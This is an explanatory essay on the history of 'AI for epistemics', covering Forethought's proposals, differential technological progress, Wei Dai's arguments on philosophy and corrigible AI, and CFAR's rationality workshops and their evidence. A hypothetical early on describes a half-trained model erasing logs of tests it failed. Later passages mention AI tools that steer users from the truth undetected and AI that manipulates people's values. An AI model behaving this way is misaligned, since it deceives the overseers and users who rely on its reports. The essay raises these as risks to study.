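# How using AI to improve human reasoning became an AI safety strategy

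## What "AI for epistemics" means, and who proposed it

AI for epistemics is the proposal to use artificial intelligence to help people and institutions find out what is true and make good decisions. *Epistemics* means the ways a person, group or society forms beliefs, and how reliably those ways lead to true beliefs. The word applies to the method as much as to the result, so a doctor who orders a blood test before making a diagnosis has better epistemics than one who guesses, even if the guess is right. Most supporters expect AI to force hard decisions on governments and companies, some of them irreversible, and they want those decisions to rest on accurate beliefs.

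*AI for AI for Epistemics*, which the research organisation Forethought released in April 2026, defines AI for epistemics in two parts. The first is "getting AI systems to give more truth-conducive answers", meaning answers that tend to leave people with true beliefs. The second is building AI tools that improve their users' reasoning. A chatbot can do well on the first and badly on the second, since someone who accepts every correct answer without checking it may become less able to judge the next question alone.

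Suppose a parent reads in a group chat that three countries have withdrawn a common children's cough syrup, and asks a chatbot about it. The first half of the proposal concerns whether the chatbot's reply is accurate, expresses the right degree of confidence, and stays the same when the parent sounds alarmed. The second half concerns what the parent can check. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of outlines for future software that Forethought helped to write, includes "provenance tracing", which would show where a claim came from and how robust it is, and "reliability tracking", which would show a speaker's past record on the topic. With these tools, the parent might find that the story began with the recall of a single batch, and that the account that posted the message has a poor record on medicines.

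Now suppose a minister has two days to decide whether to order a company to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Engineers at the company report that the half-trained model erased the logs of tests it had failed. Their managers think the fault is minor, a rival abroad is training a similar model, and the minister's own advisers disagree. The minister, who is not an engineer, has to judge how dangerous the fault is, what would be lost by halting, and whether the rival would halt too. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* also describes tools for this situation. "Automated deep briefings" would assemble the facts relevant to the decision. "Ambient superforecasting" would answer typed questions with probabilities, as accurately as the best human forecasters. Confidential monitoring systems could let each side confirm that the other had stopped, without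 exposing trade secrets. These tools help only if the minister has good reason to trust them, which a forecasting system could provide through a public record on thousands of past questions, but a briefing tool owned by the company under scrutiny could not.

A halt would buy time, which may matter a great deal. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom several writers on the subject thank for its central ideas, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that change will speed up enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI, which people in the field call an *intelligence explosion*. He thought having two years rather than two months for safety work in such a period could make an enormous difference.

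### The argument

The case for the proposal starts from the claim that many catastrophes would be mistakes that few people want. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden called them "unforced errors", a term from tennis. Hardly anyone in power wants humanity to die out or lose control to AI systems, so if either happens, misjudgment of the danger will probably be a large part of the reason. Other disasters fit the description less well. A terrorist may release a pathogen deliberately, and two states racing to build a weapon may both understand the danger but have no way to stop together. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) therefore puts tools for coordination in a separate cluster from tools for epistemics.

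The next step is that better information and judgment would prevent some of these mistakes. Information means facts, such as the erased logs in the minister's case, and judgment means drawing the right conclusions from them. A leader can have plenty of one and little of the other. Even together, they would not prevent every mistake. Finnveden points out that political and self-serving incentives already distort what people believe and will not go away by themselves. A decision-maker may also see a risk clearly and accept it because others will bear most of the harm.

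The last step is that AI can supply both. In a 2026 essay on how AI might improve or damage public understanding, Forethought gives two reasons. AI systems can do intellectual work far more cheaply and quickly than people, and they can spread knowledge beyond the specialist communities that now hold it. Finnveden adds that researchers can control what an AI system has read, so they can repeat the same experiment with different methods of reasoning and see which works best. They can't do this with human experts, who can't forget news they already know.

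Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that the same systems can also damage information and judgment. Forethought describes unintended harms, in which plausible but wrong text accumulates on subjects few readers can check, and people who let AI do their thinking lose practice at it. It also describes deliberate harms. A government or company might use AI to write propaganda tailored to each reader, bias a popular chatbot in its own favour, or monitor private conversations closely enough that people become afraid to speak. Forethought thinks AI could make human reasoning better or worse overall. It expects early gains or losses to compound, because people with good tools and information find it easier to recognise further improvements to them.

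Tools built to improve reasoning carry dangers of their own, and Forethought singles out two. *Epistemic misalignment* is its term for powerful tools that steer users away from the truth undetected. *Trust lock-in* occurs when people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, because it came first and recommends itself over its rivals. A briefing tool in the minister's office could leave out the most important fact, and the briefing would still be fluent and well organised, with no sign of the gap.

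### Related names

The epistemology of AI is a related subject in philosophy. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) describes it as the study of how much AI can contribute to knowledge and understanding. One of its questions is whether people have good grounds for beliefs that rest on the output of systems whose workings they cannot follow. Beisbart judges that the subject is not yet an established field. AI for epistemics is more practical. Its supporters want to build tools and get people to use them, and the philosophers' question becomes pressing when they have to decide which tools deserve trust.

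The programme has also had several labels. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* uses "AI intellectuals" for systems capable of sophisticated strategic thinking and analysis, and mentions the term alongside Chris Leong's "Wise AI Advisors" and a competition that Owen Cotton-Barratt and others held on the "Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy". The Future of Life Foundation prefers "AI for human reasoning". These labels differ somewhat in scope. "Wisdom" usually signals an interest in questions such as what a good society would be, and a system that predicts elections well might have nothing useful to offer on those.

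### The people and organisations

Most of the people who developed the proposal came to it through concern about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even if everyone survived. *Existential security* is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Many of the same people hold *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. People who reject longtermism can still take existential risk seriously, since extinction in this century would kill people alive now. *Transformative AI* means AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Supporters of AI for epistemics expect it to increase existential risk and to create many more hard decisions.

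Most of the authors came from two overlapping communities. Members of the effective altruism movement, which took its name in 2011, try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and they support global health and animal welfare as well as work on AI. The rationalist community formed around blog posts about common errors in human thinking and how to correct them, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Its main forum, LessWrong, opened in 2009, and the Effective Altruism Forum followed in 2014. Much of the proposal was developed on these sites, in posts that were open to replies from anyone and didn't go through journal review, so an idea could circulate long before a formal paper existed. But many of the early exchanges were between people who knew one another and shared assumptions about where AI was heading.

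The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, did much of the early academic work on existential risk. By the time it closed in April 2024, some of its researchers were working on the subject elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt, whom Forethought describes as a mathematician turned futurist, and Finnveden helped write a 2021 paper on truthful AI, meaning AI that avoids stating falsehoods. Both later published on AI for epistemics through Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies how society might get through a period of very rapid AI progress. Forethought also works on other subjects, and in October and November 2026 it published on military command, the concentration of power and the control of outer space.

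Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Foundation helps to start new organisations and projects. It is an offshoot of the Future of Life Institute, a better-known group that campaigns on AI risk. In 2025, the Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on tools for coordination and epistemics.

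80,000 Hours helped spread the idea from researchers to startup founders. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, its co-founder Benjamin Todd advised readers who expect transformative AI soon to build something useful that improves as AI does, so that if AI progress speeds up, their ability to help will too. His example was organisations that use AI to improve epistemics, which he credited Shulman with first suggesting.

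### The Brier score

Forecasting comes up in nearly every period of this history, partly because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Researchers call this kind of independent check *ground truth*, and they can use it to train or test a system. Most of these forecasts are *judgmental*, meaning that people or AI systems give probabilities for events that statistical models alone cannot predict, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by December.

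The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score for one question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

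The squaring rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The announcement affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would get the best expected score by announcing 100%.

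Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. An average of 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones, so a fair comparison requires giving everyone the same questions at the same time. Some studies use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared gap for the event happening to the squared gap for it not happening. This doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the 0.09 above becomes 0.18.

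### Chronology

- 2002–2008: Bostrom sets out the idea of existential risk and argues for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.
- 2009–2014: LessWrong opens, rationality workshops begin, a US intelligence agency starts a large forecasting tournament, and activists in Taiwan experiment with digital democracy.
- 2015–2019: Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the tournament's best forecasters in *Superforecasting*, and the writer Wei Dai presses the case for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes a philosophical answer or method a good one.
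- 2020–2022: Large language models improve quickly, and researchers propose standards for truthful AI.
- 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out d/acc, a programme of accelerating technologies that favour defence, decentralisation and democracy.
- 2024: Finnveden releases a list of projects in January, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), and a longer essay in August, as "AI for epistemics" becomes the proposal's usual name.
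- 2025: Forethought makes the case in March for accelerating AI tools that reduce existential risk, and the Future of Life Foundation's fellows work on pilot projects from July to October.
- 2026: Sourbut and Jacobson (2026), in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, announce about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge, and in November Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, reports winning one for HowTruthful, a website that lays out rated arguments for and against a statement.

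## Differential progress and the need for philosophical competence, 2002–2019

The proposal's earliest source is an idea about the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money, even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of watching them. He thought an imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals. But he was especially worried about nanotechnology that could produce microscopic robots able to copy themselves and feed on the natural environment. One release might end human life, so a ban would fail if even one country broke it.

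Governments and researchers can still affect how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. Bostrom called for *differential technological development*, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many states could build weapons with it. For biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons. In his view, an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, unless it gives responsible countries a lead over their enemies.

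Some invented numbers show how much the order can matter. Suppose a new weapon becomes available in 2040, a reliable defence follows in 2042, and the world runs a 5% risk of catastrophe in each year between them. The chance of getting through both years is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the total risk is 9.75%. Getting the defence a year earlier or the weapon a year later would cut the total risk to 5%, but getting both a year earlier would leave it unchanged. With an annual risk *h* and a gap of *g* years, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*g*, and the dates don't affect it.

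Real defences are rarely so complete. Bostrom mentioned a mousepox virus, accidentally made by Australian researchers, that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The principle also requires somebody to know in advance which research will help the defence, but a study of how a virus spreads may help both vaccine makers and weapon makers.

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected it to bring grave dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period between the development of nanotechnological weapons and defences against them. He also saw a strong case for technologies that "make us smarter individually and collectively", including information technology and ways of raising human intelligence.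 In a note he conceded that these would also make wicked people better at pursuing wicked aims, but he still judged them worth promoting. The later case for AI for epistemics is similar and faces the same objection.

### From technologies to ideas

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk at the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, widened the principle in the paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Their version, *differential intellectual progress*, means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. In AI, they wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety to outpace work on making systems more capable. The wider principle covered advances that are not technologies, such as a better theory of international cooperation or a clearer view of what humanity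 should aim for. It also applied to the question of whether technology as a whole was moving too fast for human judgment. The Effective Altruism Forum now collects writing on these questions under the topic *Differential progress*, including Finnveden's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is reducing suffering, argued that this kind of progress could benefit people with very different values. In a race to build powerful AI, each team is under pressure to produce something that can win, even if it falls well short of what the team wants and ignores what everyone else wants. If the race slows down, the teams have time to bargain over how the AI should work, and each can expect to get more of what it values than it would by gambling on victory. A more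 reflective world is therefore *positive-sum*, meaning that all sides can gain from it.

Tomasik asked readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but less than they actually did over the following centuries. He thought they would have made worse decisions, with cruder philosophy and worse politics. The relevant quantity is therefore how much wisdom a society has gained by the time it reaches a given level of technology. Tomasik left open whether faster economic growth would raise or lower that amount, since growth tends to bring trade and democracy but also brings the dangerous technology sooner.

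Tomasik gave several cases where his conclusion fails. If the people building the technology keep up their pace while everyone else stops to think, those who stop lose influence. Education can also hurt people with minority views. Most altruists would support shelters that help civilisation survive a disaster, but Tomasik expected people like him to oppose them, because survivors might spread suffering through space. If 10 people work for shelters and 1 works against, and education raises these numbers to 1,000 and 100, the net effort for shelters rises from 9 to 900. The minority is then worse off, although its share is unchanged.

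The measures Tomasik considered included several from Shulman, such as forecasting tournaments, science courts and prediction markets, which would help major institutions respond sensibly to AI. Tomasik put two question marks after that passage's heading. He pointed out that better forecasting would also speed up technology, and that armed forces might use it to accelerate an arms race.

### Whether to raise human intelligence first

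The same difficulty came up with *intelligence amplification*, which means making people smarter, for example with drugs, genetic selection or devices linked to the brain. If designing superintelligence safely is too hard for today's researchers, it might be wise to produce better researchers before anyone builds it. But smarter people would also build it sooner. Muehlhauser set out arguments on both sides in "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI" (2013), and, as Tomasik noted, Bostrom reviewed similar considerations in *Superintelligence* (2014).

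That book distinguishes *state risks*, which last as long as the world stays in some vulnerable condition, from *step risks*, which come with a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk. A society that develops faster may spend fewer years exposed to it, just as a shorter gap between weapon and defence cut the exposure in the example above. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, and building it sooner doesn't make the transition safer.

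Suppose that, at the present rate, researchers would need 15 years to build superintelligence and 20 years to learn how to control it. If amplification doubled the speed of both, they would need 7.5 and 10 years. The gap would be shorter, but superintelligence would still arrive before researchers knew how to control it. To reverse the order, amplification would have to speed up control research by more than 1.33 times (20/15) as much as it sped up the work of building superintelligence.

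Raising human intelligence might speed up work on controlling AI more than work on making it more capable. Progress in capabilities depends partly on larger computers and long experiments, which clever people can't hurry very much, while control may depend more on reasoning out a problem before anyone can learn by trial and error. The reverse is also possible, because companies pay more for capable systems than for theories of control and might hire most of the additional talent. Genetic methods also take about two decades to produce an adult researcher. AI tools that improve reasoning avoid that delay, but anyone defending them on these grounds still has to show that they help the cautious work more than the dangerous work.

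### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, thought that cleverness was the wrong thing to measure. In Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he wrote that creating friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity, seemed to require people to solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy within decades. The alternative was to solve metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy itself, well enough to program an AI to do philosophy for them. He was not optimistic about either, but thought metaphilosophy slightly easier, or at least less explored. By 2019, his argument had developed into roughly four premises:

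1. A good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right.
2. Powerful AI could make wrong answers to those questions permanent.
3. AI is likely to get better at technology faster than it gets better at philosophy.
4. Each of the known ways to avoid this outcome could easily fail.

The questions he had in mind can be practical. In one of his examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer finds that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures, and has to decide whether it would be wrong to shut the game down. Leaving it on could also be wrong, since the computer might do far more good if used for something else. A reader objected that gut feelings are a better safeguard than philosophy, because instinct will recoil if a grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. Wei Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong,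 but he thought instincts came from a narrow range of experience and couldn't be trusted about creatures nobody had met before.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai warned that a powerful AI, or a civilisation that relied on one, would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. A society with a mistaken theory of which beings matter, for example, would repeat the mistake on every planet it settled. People normally correct such errors by arguing about them, but in December 2018 Wei Dai had described how AI could damage that process too. Even a system trying to help might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or find arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Other systems might manipulate people on purpose. He expected attackers to have the advantage, because it is easier to measure whether a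 target has adopted a view than to define the difference between manipulation and useful discussion. An error could then become permanent, because the people able to correct it might no longer recognise it as an error.

### Why philosophy is hard to train

Philosophy lacks the ground truth that developers use to train and test AI systems in other subjects. Chemists and engineers can test their predictions by experiment. Wei Dai noted that a proof can settle a debate in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws, but he suspected that no fixed number of rounds is enough in philosophy. He compared philosophy to a computer that may go back and change its output and never signals that it has finished. Its current output may be the right answer, but an observer can't know whether it will change.

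Developers could ask people to rate philosophical arguments and train a system on the ratings. Wei Dai argued that this would miss parts of philosophical reasoning, which involves proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing how one does both as one learns. Ratings capture some of the evaluation, but there are few examples of people producing important new ideas, and the gradual changes in a thinker's judgment go unobserved. A system that searched for the highest-rated arguments might therefore find ones that exploit the raters' blind spots, and Wei Dai did not see how anyone could be confident of a good result, especially in the long run.

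Wei Dai also did not expect high intelligence to bring philosophical ability. He described an agent with fixed initial assumptions about how probable each possible world is, a fixed rule for revising those probabilities as evidence comes in, and a fixed goal. Such an agent could be very good at achieving its goal, but if its assumptions or rule were mistaken, it could never discover this, because it would have no way to question them. People can sometimes question their own assumptions and rules, and Wei Dai's evidence was the history of probability, in which people went from having no such concept to building formal theories of rational choice and then finding faults in those theories. He had no explanation for how humans acquired this ability, which had no obvious use to early foragers, and developers can't count on reproducing something that nobody understands.

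AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the premise in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He expected developers to create AI through a process similar to the one that produced humans, giving it a similar mix of abilities. He argued that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which might leave more room for improvement there than in technology. He also noted that the internet holds a lot of philosophical writing to learn from, while most scientific experiments yield very little data. Wei Dai answered that there is far more scientific writing than philosophical writing, and that even a few experiments can stop a science from going "off the rails". Shah agreed that this was probably right when developers train a system directly on the task, but thought it applied less to indirect methods, in which a system learns to extend human reasoning step by step and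 could apply that reasoning to either subject.

Another reason for pessimism was that the economy spends far more on technological than on philosophical progress, and Wei Dai expected AI companies to do the same. He still has the general worry, and has since discussed with Forethought whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

### Postponing the hard questions

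Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) listed five ways in which things might still go well. Humanity could solve either the important philosophical problems or metaphilosophy in advance and program the results into AI. Developers could have AI learn philosophical reasoning from real or simulated humans. These three were his own ideas, and all require a great deal of progress before or during AI development. Other people had since suggested two ways to postpone the philosophical questions, which made him slightly more optimistic.

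One is the *long reflection*, an idea he thought he had first heard from the philosopher William MacAskill. After developing AI but before settling space, humanity would agree to stop technological progress and spend thousands or even millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI. The other draws on work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, on *corrigible* AI. Such AI helps the people it works for, keeps them in control and lets them correct it. People who had it would not need to settle the nature of morality this decade. They could use the AI to stay safe and keep their share of the world's resources while they worked on moral questions for as long as they liked. An AI that pursued somebody's fixed theory of the good would not give them the chance to revise that theory.

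Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI. If researchers could build it, he thought, enough of the people overseeing it would care about philosophy to get the answers right. Those people would know that their values might drift, and could tell the AI to avoid corrupting them. They could also ask it to help with metaphilosophy. Christiano agreed that people behave badly in some circumstances and that reasoning well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described his disagreement with Wei Dai as mild and quantitative, and mostly about which problem deserved more effort.

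Postponement is attractive because nobody has to solve a two-thousand-year-old philosophical problem before an AI company reaches some technical milestone, and because people have a chance to discover and fix philosophical errors later. But it depends on the people who postpone remaining capable of good judgment, and Wei Dai gave several reasons why they might not.

Competition is the most practical of them. If many companies sell AI, customers will tend to choose systems that do what they ask, so caution would depend on ordinary users as well as careful researchers. Shah hoped that most power would stay with the overseers, but agreed it was a problem that giving a few companies or officials enormous power could corrupt them. A corrigible AI in a fast-changing world would also have to ask its overseer many unfamiliar questions, which might change what the overseer valued. Shah suggested first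 using the AI to develop a theory of how values get corrupted, and holding back the risky questions until then. Developing that theory would itself be philosophical work, and people might be unable to tell whether the AI was helping.

The long reflection avoids much of this pressure because nobody has to hurry. But the whole world would have to agree to stop developing technology and keep to that agreement for longer than any institution has lasted. Countries that distrust one another would have strong reasons to break it. Wei Dai guessed that humanity would need at least a hundred years, which he thought was not very different strategically from needing thousands.

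Some commenters doubted that the philosophy had to be so good. One asked whether a "pretty good future" might be fairly easy to reach, even if the best possible one requires answers that people may never find. Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on luck. Another commenter suggested that AI alignment might advance without firm foundations, as physics had. Soviet physicists neglected a whole family of theories for years because of a mathematical inconsistency, while physicists elsewhere found ways to work around it and produced the most precise theory in science. But those physicists could check their predictions in a laboratory, and Wei Dai's complaint was that philosophy has no equivalent test.

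Neither side had experimental evidence in 2019, and Shah said he had removed his optimistic remark from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it. He and Wei Dai disagreed less than their long exchange suggests. Shah had granted early on that somebody should think about how to ensure that the people in charge of AI care about getting these questions right, understand how their own values might drift, and are cautious enough to act on that understanding.

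## Rationality training as an early route to AI safety, 2009–2025

While Wei Dai was asking how an AI might learn philosophy, other people worried about AI were trying to improve human reasoning. Yudkowsky had been blogging on the subject since 2006, in posts he later grouped into what readers call the "sequences". LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* condenses one of the earliest, "The Martial Art of Rationality", to the claim that rationality is a technique people can train. LessWrong opened in 2009 and gave his readers a place to practise on one another's arguments.

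In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, which he posted that March, Yudkowsky treated religion as a symptom of a wider failure of reasoning that would remain even if religion disappeared. He therefore asked what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would improve their reasoning in general until they gave up religious belief on their own.

The same approach suited AI. No AI catastrophe had happened, and the case for worrying rested on several steps of abstract argument about machines that did not exist. Familiar errors of judgment could easily distort it. Yudkowsky liked to discuss one of these, the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable when it has more details. If a deadly pandemic has a 10% chance of happening and half of such pandemics would start in a laboratory, the chance of one that starts in a laboratory is only 5%, however vivid the story.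 A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Yudkowsky speak on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", thought the example ridiculous because "plausible" and "probable" mean different things.

People in this circle hoped that better thinkers would take AI risk seriously and also work on it well. Anna Salamon, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on differential intellectual progress, later recalled wanting to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, partly because she thought it helped people follow the argument about AI. Her concern about AI also influenced which students she admitted, which makes it hard to test whether better reasoning led people to take AI risk seriously. Students who left more worried about AI might have been reasoning better, or they might have been agreeing with the teachers who had picked them.

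### What a workshop taught

Salamon and her colleagues ran their first training camps under the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In July 2012 they gave a separate corporation its present name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. By the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff on $3,500 a month. *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising appeal from that December, described the aim as building a community of people who get things done, form accurate beliefs and want to improve the world.

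A typical workshop lasted four days and cost about $4,000. Instructors taught students to set a timer for five minutes and try to solve a problem before calling it hopeless, to decide in advance what event would prompt them to act on a plan, and to treat emotions as information. Much of this concerned personal effectiveness. Benjamin Hoffman, who attended more than once, thought the classes worked and had improved greatly since 2011, but was disappointed that "a lot of epistemic rationality stuff" had dropped out.

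Double crux, a method for handling disagreements, stayed closer to the original purpose. A *crux* is a belief that would change someone's mind on the main question if it turned out to be false. In an example from CFAR, one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and another disagrees. They look for a second statement they disagree about, such as the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If the first person would give up on uniforms on learning that this claim was false, and the second would accept them on learning that it was true, they have found a double crux.

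The pair starts by making the disagreement specific. "Students feel better about themselves" is too vague, so they might ask whether fewer students report teasing about clothes after a school introduces uniforms. Each person then lists their cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a match, both imagine the answer going each way and check whether they would really change their minds. If the shared crux is still too abstract to investigate, they look for another one beneath it.

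A claim is a better crux the more its truth or falsehood would change both people's minds. Suppose both would be 90% confident in uniforms if the claim about clothes were true and 20% confident if it were false. The first thinks the claim 80% likely, which makes her 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% confident in uniforms. The second thinks it 30% likely and so is 41% confident. If a good study settles the claim, they will agree. But if the claim could move them only between 50% and 60%, they would differ on uniforms by only 5 points, and any larger disagreement would have to come from something else.

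CFAR admitted that it hadn't worked out how people find cruxes. It had no trial of the method to show readers, so it asked them for anecdotes about using it. Some people have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough, so no single reason is a crux. Angry people may hear a request for their underlying reasons as a trap. A reader raised a deeper problem. People who disagree about what counts as evidence may trace every dispute back to that disagreement and have no shared way to settle it.

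### Calibration

People are well *calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In the Credence Game, software from the same circle, players answered questions and said how confident they were. Its designer, who posts on LessWrong as Academian, scored players with a logarithmic rule. For a question with two possible answers, such a rule can award 100 × log₂(2*p*) points, where *p* is the probability the player gave to the right answer. Someone who says 90% gains 85 points when right and loses 232 when wrong. A player who says 90% but is right only three times in four averages about 6 points a question, and would average about 19 by saying 75%.

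The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. The mathematician Jonah Sinick made this point in a comment on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016), which had used the Brier score as a slogan. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.02, although the second person was far more wrong. If they had forecast 50% and 40%, their scores would differ by 0.11. Under the logarithmic rule above, the one-in-a-million forecaster would score about 1,330 points lower than the 1% forecaster, and the gap between 50% and 40% would be 32 points. People who study unlikely catastrophes therefore have good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

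### The centre's evidence

In 2012 the centre randomised admission for some applicants to its first camps, giving places to 15 and using 17 others as a control group. A year later, those admitted showed no visible gain in income, happiness or exercise, but they did improve on brief measures of emotional stability and *self-efficacy*, the belief that one can deal with problems. With groups this small, researchers have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which would be remarkable for a short camp. The survey also covered many outcomes, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. Staff had also tried to score applicants' reasoning from interviews, but they dropped the measure because the scores were unreliable.

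*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) reported a larger survey without a control group. Keys, who worked for the centre, asked people to fill in a questionnaire about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first, 135 completed the second. Keys reported changes as *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the first answers. A *d* of 0.3 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. Thirteen of the 24 measures in the summary improved significantly, including the first eight below.

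| Measure | Change (*d*) | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
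| Social support | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking | 0.02 | No |

Most of these figures are self-reported. Keys warned that workshops may have taught students which answers sounded good, especially about planning for obstacles and using emotions well. The two largest effects in the table are based on those items.

Keys checked other explanations for the gain. People who didn't reply may have benefited less, but two workshops with an 88% response rate showed the same average gain as the whole sample. Students might have improved with age anyway, but those who waited longer before the second survey had not improved more, which makes steady growth an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out that people sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover, perhaps within a few months. Keys's evidence on this was a poll of five staff members,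 who thought on average that students arrived at a slightly better time than usual. A randomised control group would have dealt with the problem, but the centre did not want to turn eager applicants away for a year.

The study also provides little evidence on whether students formed more accurate beliefs, which Keys did not focus on. It included questions on calibration and two common biases, giving each question to half the students before the workshop and the other half afterwards so that nobody saw it twice. Students showed no significant bias on these questions even before the workshop, so there was no measurable bias for it to correct. In the logic puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and students had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking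 at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

In 2016 the centre surveyed former students about their careers, and staff judged that 18% had a higher expected impact on the world. They counted people only if they were on a high-impact path substantially better than their old one and the centre had played a significant role in the change. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong post, criticised the measure for relying on people's memories and on a scale that no other programme used. Keys replied that standard psychological tests were a useful check that workshops did something, but gave poor guidance on how to improve them, because results took months to arrive and staff needed data from several workshops to tell a real change from noise.

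### The turn to AI safety

In December 2016 Salamon announced that the centre would concentrate on people working to reduce existential risk. She thought AI safety was held back more by poor collective reasoning than by a shortage of supporters. She wrote that AI safety was a research problem and that "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." She therefore wanted instructors to spread thinking skills without promoting their own views on AI. She called this "Brier boosting", in contrast to signal boosting.

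The change was partly a matter of openness, since staff had been running specialised AI safety programmes since about 2015. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon (2016) admitted that she had handled this badly in the past, especially with two colleagues who joined in 2012 intending to create an organisation that favoured no particular cause. She promised that students would hear all the relevant information, including evidence that might lead them away from the centre's conclusions, and would meet skilled thinkers who disagreed with it. In a discussion that Zolayvar (2016) started, Salamon described the aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she had not found a clear way to say it.

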